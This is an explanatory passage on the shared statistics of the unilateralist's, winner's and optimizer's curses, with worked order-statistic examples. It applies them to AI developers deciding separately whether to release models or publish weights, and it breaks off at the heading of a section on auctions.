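# The mathematics of the unilateralist's curse: its links to the winner's curse and the optimizer's curse

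## What do the three curses have in common?

The unilateralist's curse is that a group tends to take an action too often when any one of its well-meaning members can take it alone. Two older ideas rest on the same arithmetic. The winner's curse is that the winner of an auction for something of uncertain value tends to have overestimated that value. The optimizer's curse is that the option with the highest estimated value tends to turn out worse than its estimate. In all three cases, the highest of several honest estimates determines what happens, and that estimate is usually too high.

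The standard case of the winner's curse is an oil lease. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, describes many oil companies bidding for the drilling rights to one parcel of land. The amount of oil is hard to estimate, so the companies' experts give widely varying figures, some far too high and some too low. The highest bid wins. Companies bid less than their estimates to leave room for profit, but if every company takes 30 percent off, the one with the highest estimate still gets the lease, as the economist John Kagel explained in AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*. So the lease tends to go to the company whose experts overestimated the most. That company may lose money, and even if it makes a profit, it will probably make less than it planned.

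Suppose a planner has ten possible projects and money for one. Her analysts estimate the value of each, and she funds the one with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that on average the chosen project will be worth less than its estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased. They imagine an executive in this position who rightly "can't help but feel a bit skeptical" of a seemingly fair analysis, in a passage that *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* reproduces.

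The last case has higher stakes. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical in which any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the planet by releasing sulfate aerosols, fine particles that reflect sunlight. Each nation decides separately. Nineteen decide against it, but one estimates that the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead anyway, and the global average temperature drops by almost one degree. The paper also gives real examples. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two European rabbits into Australia, which many other people could have done but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

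### The terms

The *true value* of an action or object, written V*, is what it is really worth. Nobody observes it when the decision is made. Drilling eventually reveals roughly what an oil tract is worth, but for many decisions the true value is never revealed, so the term needs a definition. Smith and Winkler define it as the expected value that an analyst would reach with unlimited time, money and computing power (reprinted in Ben-Haim's 2019 *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*). A real study might cost $50,000 when the full analysis would cost millions. The study's error is the difference between its answer and the one the full analysis would give.

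An estimate is the true value plus an error. It is *unbiased* if the errors average out to zero, so that over many estimates of the same kind, the overestimates and underestimates cancel out. A company's estimates can be unbiased even if it is badly wrong about every tract, as long as its errors balance.

The *standard deviation* measures the typical size of the errors and is the square root of the average squared error. The *normal curve* is a symmetric bell shape in which small errors are common and large ones are rare. About 68 percent of errors under a normal curve lie within one standard deviation of zero, and about 95 percent lie within two. Suppose a tract is worth $100 million and the companies' errors follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of $30 million. Each company then has about a one-in-six chance of valuing the tract above $130 million, so about three out of twenty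 companies will do so.

Errors are *independent* when knowing one estimator's mistake doesn't help predict another's. In a small example from Smith and Winkler, also in the pages that Ben-Haim reprints, a planner compares two projects of equal true value, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by some fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high three times in four, and she picks a project with a high estimate. She underestimates only when both are too low, one time in four. On average, she overestimates the chosen project's value by half the fixed amount (three quarters minus one quarter). If both estimates instead depend on one shared assumption, so that they are always high together or low together, choosing between them adds no bias and the average overestimate is zero. *Correlated errors*, which estimators share because they rely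 on the same data, methods or assumptions, weaken the curse in this way. They don't make the individual estimates more accurate, and in this example both are still too high half the time.

An object has a *common value* when it is worth the same to everyone who might get it. Oil in the ground comes close, but a family portrait does not, because someone who outbids strangers for a picture of her grandmother may want it more than they do without having made a mistake. Bostrom and colleagues similarly assume that the value of the aerosol programme is its contribution to the common good, which is the same whichever nation carries it out. Without that assumption, the twentieth nation might just have different interests, and nobody could infer from nineteen refusals that it had misjudged anything.

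We set the value of doing nothing at zero, so an action is worth taking if its true value is above zero and harmful if it is below. A *naive actor* acts whenever their own raw estimate is above zero and ignores what they could infer from the fact that nobody else has acted.

### The shared structure

When several companies estimate the value of a single object, the estimate of a company chosen in advance, such as the first alphabetically, equals the true value on average. The highest estimate is never below that company's estimate and is sometimes above it, so the highest estimate exceeds the true value on average. This average excess is the *expected overestimate*, and it grows with the number of estimates.

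Ed Capen, one of the engineers who named the winner's curse, liked to demonstrate this with his own weight. He told AAPG Explorer, the magazine of the American Association of Petroleum Geologists, that he asked an audience of 600 at a 1970 meeting of petroleum engineers to guess it and then polled them. Some guessed too high and more guessed too low, so the audience as a whole did not overestimate his weight. But if the guesses had been bids in an auction, the winner would have been one of the people who guessed too high.

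The three curses are *selection effects*, distortions that come from which estimates people act on rather than how they made them. None of them requires anyone to be greedy, careless or dishonest. Smith and Winkler attribute the planner's disappointment to the way she selects, not to bias in the estimates. Bostrom and colleagues give their actors symmetric errors and purely altruistic motives, and the harmful action still happens too often. A selection effect is easy to miss because checking any single estimator before the selection would reveal nothing wrong.

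The three curses also differ in some important ways. The oil companies and the nations produce many estimates of one thing, while the planner has one estimate for each of many projects. Her projects may differ in true value, and if one is far better than the others, she will nearly always choose it because of its true value rather than an error in her estimates. Her expected overestimate then shrinks towards zero.

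The three curses also differ in the damage they do. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, points out that if the estimates are all equally reliable, the project with the highest estimate is still the sensible pick. The planner's mistake is to believe that estimate. A bidder who makes the same mistake pays too much, because the price depends on the estimate. The nations' estimates determine whether the aerosols go up at all, which happens if even one estimate, and therefore the highest, is above zero. (The nation that launches may be only the second or third most optimistic, if it is quicker.) The oil company bears its own loss, but the other nineteen nations have to live with the colder climate too.

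### Where the ideas came from

Research on the winner's curse began after Atlantic Refining won nearly everything it bid on at a lease sale in the Gulf of Mexico in the early 1960s. The expense left the company in financial difficulty for a couple of years, and its managers asked the research department for help. According to AAPG Explorer, Bill Campbell started the work, and he and Robert Clapp built a computer simulation that played out the bidding 20,000 times. Capen took over Campbell's part in 1965. The company began using the resulting strategy in 1967, and in 1971 the three men published it in "Competitive Bidding in High Risk Situations", where the term "winner's curse" first appeared. Some of the managers and lawyers were reluctant to publish, but the researchers saw an advantage in it because rivals who understood the problem would also bid less. The economist Robert Wilson had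 already considered the same problem in 1969.

Smith and Winkler, both at Duke University's business school, named the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper in *Management Science*. The post *The optimizer's curse* describes work that its writer did independently with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu on the same bias in decision trees, which are diagrams of successive choices and chance events. Their paper, "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees", came out in 2007 and has since been cited three times, a low count that the post attributes partly to the paper's title.

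The unilateralist's curse came from philosophers at Oxford. A draft must have existed by 2012, because Armstrong (2012) presents *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse* as an addendum to it. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) set out the argument in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, a working paper of the Future of Humanity Institute, and *Social Epistemology* published the journal version online in January 2016. The working paper already drew on auction theory explicitly, describing the winner's curse and the unilateralist's curse as having the same basic structure but differing in the actors' goals and the kind of decision they face.

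### Why the question arises for AI

Several companies can now each build a powerful AI system and decide for themselves whether it is safe to release. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) tracks the computing power of five of the top developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* adds a report on six leading firms in China. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* of a "sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI", and says the risk depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong. If each developer makes that decision separately, the one with the most optimistic estimate decides for all of them. Gleave (2025), in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, similarly concluded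 from the spread of developers across several nations that people are only as safe as the least safe model.

Armstrong (2016) singled out AI in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*. He thought that existing institutions already keep the curse in check in many fields, and that it matters most where technology is new, regulation is poor, or there is a small chance of extreme harm. He wrote that all three conditions would apply to future AI, though not to the AI of 2016.

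Competition is a separate worry. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a contest between the United States and China risks leading each side to cut corners on safety for fear of losing. The unilateralist's curse would operate even among developers who wanted only the common good and were under no time pressure, so removing the pressure to race would not remove the curse. A shared rule might remove it, and some developers have asked for one. On 2 December 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all called for strict limits on the same day. The companies may have had reasons other than the curse.

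AI developers do not fit the simple model exactly. Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends on how a developer trains, tests and safeguards its system, so a release by one company may be worth more than a similar release by another. This fits poorly with the common-value assumption. The assumption holds better for a narrower decision, such as publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make it run), because anyone can then use the model and it matters much less who released it. The developers' errors are probably not fully independent either, since they read much of the same research and run similar tests. As with the planner's two projects, correlated errors make a lone optimist less likely, but they make it more likely that all the developers are wrong at the same time.

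## How far above the truth is the highest of many honest estimates?

Suppose several developers have built comparable AI systems, and each estimates what publishing the weights would be worth to the world. Publication would do harm, with a true value V* of −$10 billion. The estimates are unbiased and independent, and their errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of $10 billion. How high will the highest estimate be? Most of the steps used to answer this work for errors with any distribution.

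### The distribution of the highest estimate

Write F(x) for the probability that one developer's estimate is at or below some value x. The highest of n estimates is at or below x only if all n of them are. Because the estimates are independent, we can multiply their probabilities:

Probability that the highest estimate is at or below x = F(x)ⁿ

If each of ten developers has a 90 percent chance of staying below some figure, the chance that all ten stay below it is only 35 percent (0.9 to the tenth power).

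If errors are independent and symmetric around zero, each estimate has an even chance of falling below the truth, so all n estimates fall below it with probability (½)ⁿ. The highest estimate is therefore too high with probability 1 − (½)ⁿ. This probability is 75 percent for two estimates, as in the planner's choice between two projects, 97 percent for five and 99.9 percent for ten. It doesn't depend on the size of the errors.

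To find the average of the highest estimate, we need its density, which measures how much probability lies near each value. The density of a single estimate, f(x), is the slope of F(x). Differentiating F(x)ⁿ gives the density of the highest:

n · F(x)ⁿ⁻¹ · f(x)

Any of the n estimates could be the highest, which gives the factor n. That estimate must equal x, which gives the factor f(x), and the other n − 1 must fall below x.

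Ben-Haim compares this density with that of a single estimate. Their ratio is n · F(x)ⁿ⁻¹, which rises with x. With ten estimators, the ratio is about one fiftieth at the median, so the highest estimate is rarely near the median, and almost ten far out in the upper tail. The ratio equals one where F(x) is (1/n) to the power 1/(n − 1), which is the 77th percentile for ten estimators and the 95th for a hundred. The density of the highest estimate is lower than that of a single estimate below this point and higher above it. Both densities integrate to one, so taking the highest estimate moves probability from lower values to higher ones, which raises the average.

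### The size of the expected overestimate

Each developer's estimate is V* + σZ, where σ is the standard deviation and Z is a standard normal error (mean zero, standard deviation one). Adding V* to every error, or multiplying every error by σ, doesn't change which is highest, so the highest estimate is V* plus σ times the highest Z. Wu and Tong (2026), in *orderStatMoments*, state the same rule for every rank. The expected overestimate is σ times a number that depends only on n, so it does not depend on the true value.

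For two estimators, we can calculate by hand how far the higher estimate is above the truth on average. The higher of two errors is their average plus half the gap between them. Their average is zero in the long run, so the answer is half the average gap. The difference between two independent standard normal errors has a standard deviation of √2, and its average size, ignoring the sign, is 2/√π, or about 1.13. Half of that is about 0.56.

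With three estimators, the distance from the lowest estimate to the highest is half the sum of the three gaps between pairs, so it averages 1.69. By symmetry, the highest estimate is on average half that distance above zero, or 0.85. *A Short Note on the Average Maximal Number of Balls in a Bin* (Michelen, 2019) also lists exact expressions for four and five estimators, but these involve inverse cosines, and nobody knows a formula that works for every n.

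Statisticians compute the other averages numerically from the density. Teichroew (1956), in *Tables of Expected Values of Order Statistics and Products of Order Statistics*, published them to ten decimal places for samples of up to twenty. Seventy years later, Wu and Tong checked a hundred of them with their own software and found one misprint or miscalculation, in the last digits. The second column below gives the expected highest error in standard deviations, and the other two give approximations to it.

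| Number of estimators | Expected highest error | Growth law, √(2 ln n) | Blom's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.67 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.79 | 1.18 |
| 6 | 1.27 | 1.89 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 1.55 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.45 | 1.87 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.80 | 2.24 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 2.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 3.23 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 | 4.85 |

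With two developers, the higher estimate averages −$10 billion plus $5.6 billion, or −$4.4 billion, so it still counts against publishing. With four, the highest estimate averages slightly above zero. With ten it averages +$5.4 billion, and with a hundred, +$15.1 billion, although the system is just as harmful and each developer just as careful.

The highest estimate also becomes more predictable as the group grows, so in a large group it is almost certain to be far above the truth. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for the highest estimate's standard deviation. That standard deviation is σ for one estimator, about 0.59σ for ten and about 0.43σ for a hundred.

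The numbers in the table are for normally distributed errors. If errors were spread evenly between two limits, the highest error could never pass the upper limit, 1.73 standard deviations above zero, however many people made estimates. With heavy-tailed errors, the highest estimate can be much further off than in the table.

### The growth law

Going from ten estimators to a hundred adds 0.97 standard deviations to the expected overestimate, but going from a hundred to a thousand adds only 0.73. It takes more than five hundred estimators to double the expected overestimate for ten. When the number of estimators n is large, the expected overestimate grows like √(2 ln n), where ln is the natural logarithm.

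The highest of n errors should be somewhere near the value that only one error in n exceeds. If the errors follow a normal curve, the chance of exceeding x standard deviations shrinks roughly like exp(−x²/2). Setting that equal to 1/n and solving for x gives a rough estimate of √(2 ln n) standard deviations for the highest error. Because the chance falls so quickly as x grows, it takes a much larger group to make the highest error only slightly larger.

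A proof in *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) shows that the expected highest error can never exceed σ√(2 ln n):

1. Choose any positive number t and look at exp(t × error) for each estimator. The largest of these n quantities cannot exceed their sum.
2. For a normal error, exp(t × error) averages exp(t²σ²/2), so the sum averages n · exp(t²σ²/2).
3. The average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality). Taking logarithms, t times the expected highest error is therefore at most ln n + t²σ²/2.
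4. Dividing by t gives a ceiling of (ln n)/t + tσ²/2. The ceiling is lowest when t = √(2 ln n)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln n).

The derivation of the upper bound doesn't assume independence, so the bound also holds for correlated errors. For independent errors, the same paper quotes a lower bound of about 0.68σ√(ln n), which is exact for two estimators. Both bounds grow as √(ln n), so the overestimate does too when errors are independent.

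The ceiling is, however, a poor estimate of the actual figure for any group of realistic size. For ten estimators it is 2.15, about 40 percent above the true 1.54. It is 21 percent too high for a hundred estimators and still 8 percent too high for a million. *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions* (DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov, 2014) recommends against using it as an approximation unless n is "fantastically large". If a regulator saw only the highest of ten developers' estimates and wanted to correct it, the right amount to subtract would be $15.4 billion on average. Subtracting the ceiling, $21.5 billion, could be enough to block a release that was worth making.

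One remedy is to add the next term, which *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018) gives as −(ln ln n + ln 4π − 2γ)/√(8 ln n), where γ is about 0.577. This lowers the figure to 1.63 for ten estimators and 2.56 for a hundred.

Blom's formula is simpler and closer. It starts from percentiles. The highest of n independent draws sits, on average, at the fraction n/(n + 1) of the way up the distribution, so the highest of ten is at about the 91st percentile. Reading that percentile off the normal curve gives 1.34, which is too low, because percentiles near the top are further and further apart in standard deviations. Blom therefore used a slightly higher fraction:

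(n − 0.375)/(n + 0.25)

For ten estimators this is 9.625/10.25, or 0.939. Any spreadsheet can find the value that exceeds 93.9 percent of a standard normal distribution, which is 1.55. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Estimating the sample mean and standard deviation from the sample size*, explain that the best constant rises with n, from 0.330 for two, and that Blom chose 0.375 as a compromise for all n. Balakrishnan and colleagues offer an alternative that needs only a calculator, (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, for groups of between two and a hundred million. It gives 1.54 for ten and 2.50 for a hundred.

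### Less noise or fewer estimators?

The expected overestimate is proportional to σ but grows very slowly with n. In a large group, making everyone more accurate therefore reduces it far more than removing a few people does.

The highest estimate among the hundred developers overshoots by $25.1 billion on average. If every developer halves the standard deviation of its errors to $5 billion, the overshoot halves to $12.5 billion. If their accuracy stays the same, the number of developers would have to fall to six to reduce the overshoot by about as much, to $12.7 billion. Removing one of the hundred would lower the overshoot by only about 0.1 percent.

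However, a developer that averages independent studies of equal quality needs four of them to halve its standard deviation, and repeating the same study with the same flawed assumption wouldn't help at all.

The number of developers matters more in small groups. Halving the noise among five developers lowers the expected overestimate from 1.16 to 0.58 times the original standard deviation, and cutting their number to two lowers it to 0.56. Removing one developer from a group of five lowers it by 11 percent, as much as reducing the noise in all five estimates by 11 percent. If only a handful of companies can build a system, one more joining them noticeably raises the expected overestimate.

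Two groups with the same average overestimate can differ in how often their highest estimate is above zero. The highest estimate averages about +$2.6 billion for both the hundred accurate developers and the six noisy ones, but it varies much less in the larger group, so it is above zero more often. The probability that at least one developer favours publishing is 1 − F(0)ⁿ, which is about 90 percent for the hundred and about 65 percent for the six.

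### The lowest estimate and the ranks in between

When any developer can publish alone, the highest estimate determines whether publication goes ahead. If every developer has a veto, publication goes ahead only when the lowest estimate is above zero. If at least k developers must agree, it goes ahead only when the k-th highest estimate is above zero. Statisticians call the value at a given rank an *order statistic*.

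The density of the k-th highest estimate follows the same reasoning as before. One estimate has to land at x, k − 1 have to be above it, and n − k have to be below it:

n!/((k − 1)!(n − k)!) · F(x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ · (1 − F(x))ᵏ⁻¹ · f(x)

Here n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1, and the fraction is the number of ways to assign the developers to those places. When k is 1, the formula gives the density of the highest estimate.

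For five developers, the expected errors from the highest estimate to the lowest are 1.16, 0.50, 0, −0.50 and −1.16 standard deviations. In the example, their ranked estimates average +$1.6 billion, −$5 billion, −$10 billion, −$15 billion and −$21.6 billion. The lowest estimate is, on average, as much too pessimistic as the highest is too optimistic, because a normal curve is symmetric. A veto therefore has its own selection effect, which works against action. If publishing were really worth +$10 billion, the lowest of the five estimates would average −$1.6 billion.

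Requiring even one supporter removes much of the optimism. Among ten developers, the expected error is 1.54 standard deviations for the highest estimate, 1.00 for the second highest and 0.66 for the third. A majority vote removes nearly all of it. With five voters, a majority needs three, and the third-highest estimate is the median, which has an expected error of zero. With ten voters, a majority needs six, and the sixth-highest estimate is on average 0.12 standard deviations too low, so a strict majority vote in an even-numbered group is slightly biased towards inaction.

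## How does the chance of a harmful action grow with the number of actors?

When ten developers assess a publication that would do $10 billion of harm, their highest estimate of its value averages +$5.4 billion. We can't calculate the probability that at least one of them would publish from this average alone. Bostrom and colleagues derive it from a simple model.

### The model

Any of n actors can take an action whose true value V* is the same whoever takes it. Each actor's estimate is V* plus an error, and the errors are independent. F(d) is the probability that an error is at or below d. The actors are naive, so each acts if its own estimate is above zero.

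If V* is negative, an actor goes wrong only when its error is larger than the size of the harm, −V*. It holds back with probability F(−V*). Because the errors are independent, all n actors hold back with probability F(−V*)ⁿ, and at least one acts with probability:

P = 1 − F(−V*)ⁿ

This is the same as the 1 − F(0)ⁿ used earlier for the developers, except that F now describes errors rather than estimates. Bostrom and colleagues use normal errors with a standard deviation of one, so V* is measured in standard deviations. For the developers, the harm and the standard deviation are both $10 billion, so V* is −1.

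The last column below gives the harm, in standard deviations, at which the action is as likely to happen as not.

| Number of actors | P when V* = −1 | P when V* = −2 | Harm at which P is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 0 |
| 2 | 29.2% | 4.5% | 0.54 |
| 4 | 49.9% | 8.8% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 57.8% | 10.9% | 1.13 |
| 10 | 82.2% | 20.6% | 1.50 |
| 20 | 96.8% | 36.9% | 1.82 |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 90.0% | 2.46 |

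At V* = −1, the probability of a harmful action is 49.9 percent with four actors and passes 50 percent only with a fifth. Bostrom and colleagues mistakenly write that it passes 50 percent with four.

Each additional actor multiplies the chance that everyone holds back by the same factor, which is 0.841 when V* is −1. The first actor therefore adds 15.9 percentage points to the risk that someone acts, the fifth adds 8 and the twentieth only 0.6, because by then somebody else has almost certainly acted. While the risk is small, it grows nearly in proportion to the number of actors, so at V* = −2 five actors carry almost five times the risk of one.

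The formula also covers good actions. If V* is +1, nobody takes the action only if every actor underestimates its value by more than one standard deviation. With five actors, the chance of that is about one in ten thousand. Bostrom and colleagues therefore concentrate on harmful actions, where one actor's mistake is enough to cause the harm.

The calculation doesn't need a normal curve if we know how often each actor misjudges the action. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* gives the example of ten organisations that campaign against the mistreatment of AI systems that might have morally significant mental states. Each must decide whether to turn the subject into a national political issue now, which would be a mistake, and each judges such cases correctly 90 percent of the time. The chance that at least one of them makes the mistake is about 65 percent. If each organisation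 asked its own staff and outsiders to look for flaws in its reasoning, and this cut its error rate from 10 percent to 3 percent, that chance would fall to about 26 percent.

The essay also points out that real actors differ in reliability, and that the less reliable ones will take more of the harmful actions. The chance that no one acts is then the product of each actor's own chance of holding back. Suppose one of five actors has errors twice as large as the others'. At V* = −1, it acts 31 percent of the time instead of 16 percent, and the chance that at least one of the five acts rises from 58 to 65 percent.

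### Does the probability always rise to one?

In a footnote to their working paper, Bostrom and colleagues prove that P approaches one as the number of actors grows, unless no actor can make an error large enough to turn the estimate positive. In that case F(−V*) equals one, so F(−V*)ⁿ also equals one and P is zero for any number of actors. Otherwise F(−V*) is less than one, so F(−V*)ⁿ approaches zero as n grows, and P approaches one.

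A limit on the size of errors rules out only actions whose harm exceeds that limit. The evenly spread errors described earlier never exceed 1.73 standard deviations, so no actor would take an action with V* = −2, even among a million. But with V* = −1, at least one of five actors would take the action 69 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent under a normal curve, because moderately large errors are more common when errors are evenly spread.

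According to the working paper, pessimistic estimates increase the number of actors it takes for the problem to appear, but they don't prevent it as long as a large enough error remains possible. Suppose every actor's estimate is one standard deviation too low on average. An action with V* = −1 then looks like one with V* = −2, and a single pessimist takes it only 2.3 percent of the time. The chance that at least one of seven or eight pessimists takes it is about the same as the chance that one unbiased actor does, and with twenty pessimists it is more than twice as high. For some group sizes the pessimism and the curse will roughly cancel out, but Bostrom and colleagues think this may be rare.

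The proof also depends on the actors being naive. The post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* considers researchers who can each publish a risky paper. The paper is equally likely to be good or bad, and each researcher's impression of it is right 75 percent of the time. If the paper is bad and fifteen researchers follow their impressions, at least one of them will publish it 99 percent of the time. Researchers who treat the others' silence as evidence that the paper is bad would be far more reluctant. In the equilibrium that the post derives, each researcher with a favourable impression publishes with a probability of only about 15 percent. A bad paper is then published about 43 percent of the time, and adding more researchers barely changes this, but a good paper stays unpublished about 18 percent of the time.

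### How harmful can the action be?

The action has a 50 percent chance of being taken when F(−V*)ⁿ = ½, or F(−V*) = (½)^(1/n). For ten actors, this is 0.933. A normal error is below 1.50 standard deviations 93.3 percent of the time, so at least one of ten actors will take an action with V* = −1.50 half the time.

This level of harm is the median of the highest error. It is slightly below the average in the previous section's table because the highest error is occasionally very large, which raises the average more than the median. The CBU statistics Wiki's *Quick formula for the expected value of a Normal order statistic* roughly approximates the average with the median. For three estimators it gives 0.82, while the exact average is 0.85.

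With one developer, publication is as likely as not when its harm is zero. That level of harm rises to $11.3 billion with five developers and $24.6 billion with a hundred. It rises slowly for the same reason that the expected overestimate does, so it takes many more actors to make a much worse action likely. Four actors are enough for an even chance of an action with V* = −1, but it takes about 30 for V* = −2 and more than 500 for V* = −3. If errors are normal, adding a few actors matters most for actions whose harm is about the size of a typical error, because a far worse action will look bad to nearly everyone.

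Whether an action is "far worse" depends on how noisy the estimates are. If the developers' errors had a standard deviation of $20 billion, the same $10 billion harm would be half a standard deviation, and at least one of the five developers would publish 84 percent of the time. With a standard deviation of $5 billion, at least one would publish 11 percent of the time. Armstrong argues that small chances of extreme harm are especially hard to estimate because there is little data about them. Conclusions depend heavily on the choice of model, and different actors reach very different views. His example is gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new or stronger abilities so that scientists can study them.

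It can be hard to know how many actors there are. According to Bostrom and colleagues, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked until the late 1970s, and each had decided to keep it secret. Then staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced together the mechanism and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. An estimate of the risk of publication that counted only the four governments would have left out everyone who could work out the secret independently. Bostrom and colleagues say it may be too soon to judge whether publishing was a mistake.

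### The average improves while the highest gets worse

If the developers averaged their estimates and published only when the average was above zero, they would be much less likely to publish something harmful, because their errors would partly cancel out. The average of n independent errors has a standard deviation of σ/√n. At V* = −1, the average of five estimates is above zero only 1.3 percent of the time. If each developer decides alone, publication depends on the highest estimate, which is above zero 57.8 percent of the time. With ten estimates, the figures are 0.08 percent and 82.2 percent.

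Bostrom and colleagues compare this with Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. In its usual form, the theorem concerns a group voting on a question with a right and a wrong answer. If each voter is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. Bostrom and colleagues instead describe the theorem in terms of the group's average estimate, which tends to get closer to the truth as more people join. They call the unilateralist's curse the theorem's "obverse" because the highest estimate tends to get further from the truth as the group grows.

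Both results assume that people are fallible but judge better than chance. They differ in how the group uses those judgments. A majority of the fifteen researchers with 75 percent accuracy would wrongly favour the bad paper only 1.7 percent of the time. Adding two more researchers would make that majority more reliable, but it would also add two people who could each publish the paper on their own.

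Condorcet's theorem also holds under weaker assumptions. The working paper cites Grofman, Owen and Feld, who showed that voters need to be right more than half the time only on average, and Ladha, who showed that the theorem still holds when votes are somewhat correlated. Strong correlation is a more serious problem, both for a group that averages its members' judgments and for one whose members act alone.

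### What if the actors share their errors?

We can add correlated errors to the model by splitting each actor's error into a part that everyone shares and a private part:

error = √ρ × shared part + √(1 − ρ) × private part

Both parts are independent normal errors with a standard deviation of one, so each actor's total error also has a standard deviation of one. The correlation between any two actors' errors is ρ, which ranges from zero, when they share none of their error, to one, when they share all of it.

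A proof in *The graph alignment problem* (2024) splits correlated normal variables into shared and private parts in this way to study the largest of them. The shared part moves every estimate by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which one is highest. The highest error is therefore the shared part plus the highest private part, each times its multiplier. The shared part averages zero, so the expected overestimate is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be with independent errors. *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution* (Owen and Steck, 1962) shows how to get the averages for every rank from the independent case.

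At a correlation of 0.5, √(1 − ρ) is about 0.71, so the expected overestimate for ten developers falls from $15.4 billion to $10.9 billion. The highest estimate then averages +$0.9 billion instead of +$5.4 billion. At a correlation of 0.9, the expected overestimate falls to $4.9 billion.

To find the probability of a harmful action, we first fix the shared part at some value s. The private parts are still independent, so the chance that everyone holds back is F((−V* − √ρ s)/√(1 − ρ))ⁿ, where F is the standard normal distribution. We then average this over all values of s and subtract the result from one. With V* = −1, the chance that at least one actor acts is:

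| Number of actors | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 29% | 25% | 20% |
| 5 | 58% | 41% | 26% |
| 10 | 82% | 54% | 30% |
| 20 | 97% | 65% | 34% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 84% | 41% |

The probability of a harmful action still rises towards one as the group grows, unless the actors' errors are perfectly correlated, but it can rise very slowly. It reaches one half with about four actors if their errors are independent, eight or nine if the correlation is 0.5, and more than seven hundred if it is 0.9.

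Such correlations can be high in practice. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* describes a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine used the same five pieces of information to forecast how many pages the magazine would sell each year. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. In other studies the paper cites, correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, from 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and from 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting.

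These figures are correlations between forecasts, but the model uses correlations between errors. Two forecasters who both correctly expect a good year and then a bad one will have highly correlated forecasts even if their errors are unrelated. The figures therefore show that experts often agree, but not how much of that agreement comes from shared errors.

Broomell and Budescu explain the agreement with a model in which each expert takes a weighted average of several pieces of information and adds some private noise. Experts agree more when they weight the information similarly. Correlation between the pieces of information is especially important, because it tends to make experts agree even when they rely on different pieces. Two developers may therefore gain little independence from running different safety tests if the tests share a weakness. Discussion can also make experts' judgments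 more alike. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's publication, mentions research in which an assertive participant swayed colleagues so much that the final decision reflected that person's preferences.

### How many independent actors are they worth?

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how many independent sources would be as informative as a larger number of correlated ones. As Broomell and Budescu present the result, n equally correlated experts are worth this many independent ones:

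n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula holds because averaging reduces the private parts of the errors but not the shared part. The average error therefore has a variance (the square of its standard deviation) of ρ + (1 − ρ)/n, which can't fall below ρ however many experts there are. At a correlation of 0.5, five experts are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, twenty are equivalent to 1.9, and no number is equivalent to more than two. If the errors of the thirteen people at *Time* were as correlated as their forecasts, the group would be equivalent to only 1.6 independent forecasters.

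That count applies to a group that averages its estimates. Correlated actors who decide alone also count as fewer than their number, but the reduction is smaller. At V* = −1 and a correlation of 0.5, five actors are about as likely to take the harmful action as three independent ones, twenty as likely as about six, and a hundred as likely as about eleven. So a hundred developers with this correlation would have the combined knowledge of fewer than two independent developers but the unilateral risk of about eleven. Correlation reduces the benefit of pooling estimates more than it reduces the curse. At V* = −1, the average of a hundred estimates would practically never be above zero if they were independent, but would be about 8 percent of the time at a correlation of 0.5.

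With a correlation of one, all the actors make the same estimate and the group behaves like a single actor. The chance of a harmful action at V* = −1 is then 15.9 percent for any number of actors. If the shared estimate is too high, a vote, a veto or a second opinion from another actor would not catch the error. Among five actors, the average number who favour the action is 0.8 at any correlation, but their mistakes coincide more often as the correlation rises. When at least one of the five favours the harmful action, the average number in favour is 1.4 if their errors are independent, 1.9 at a correlation of 0.5, 3.1 at 0.9 and five at a correlation of one.

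## Why is winning an auction bad news, and how should a bidder correct for it?

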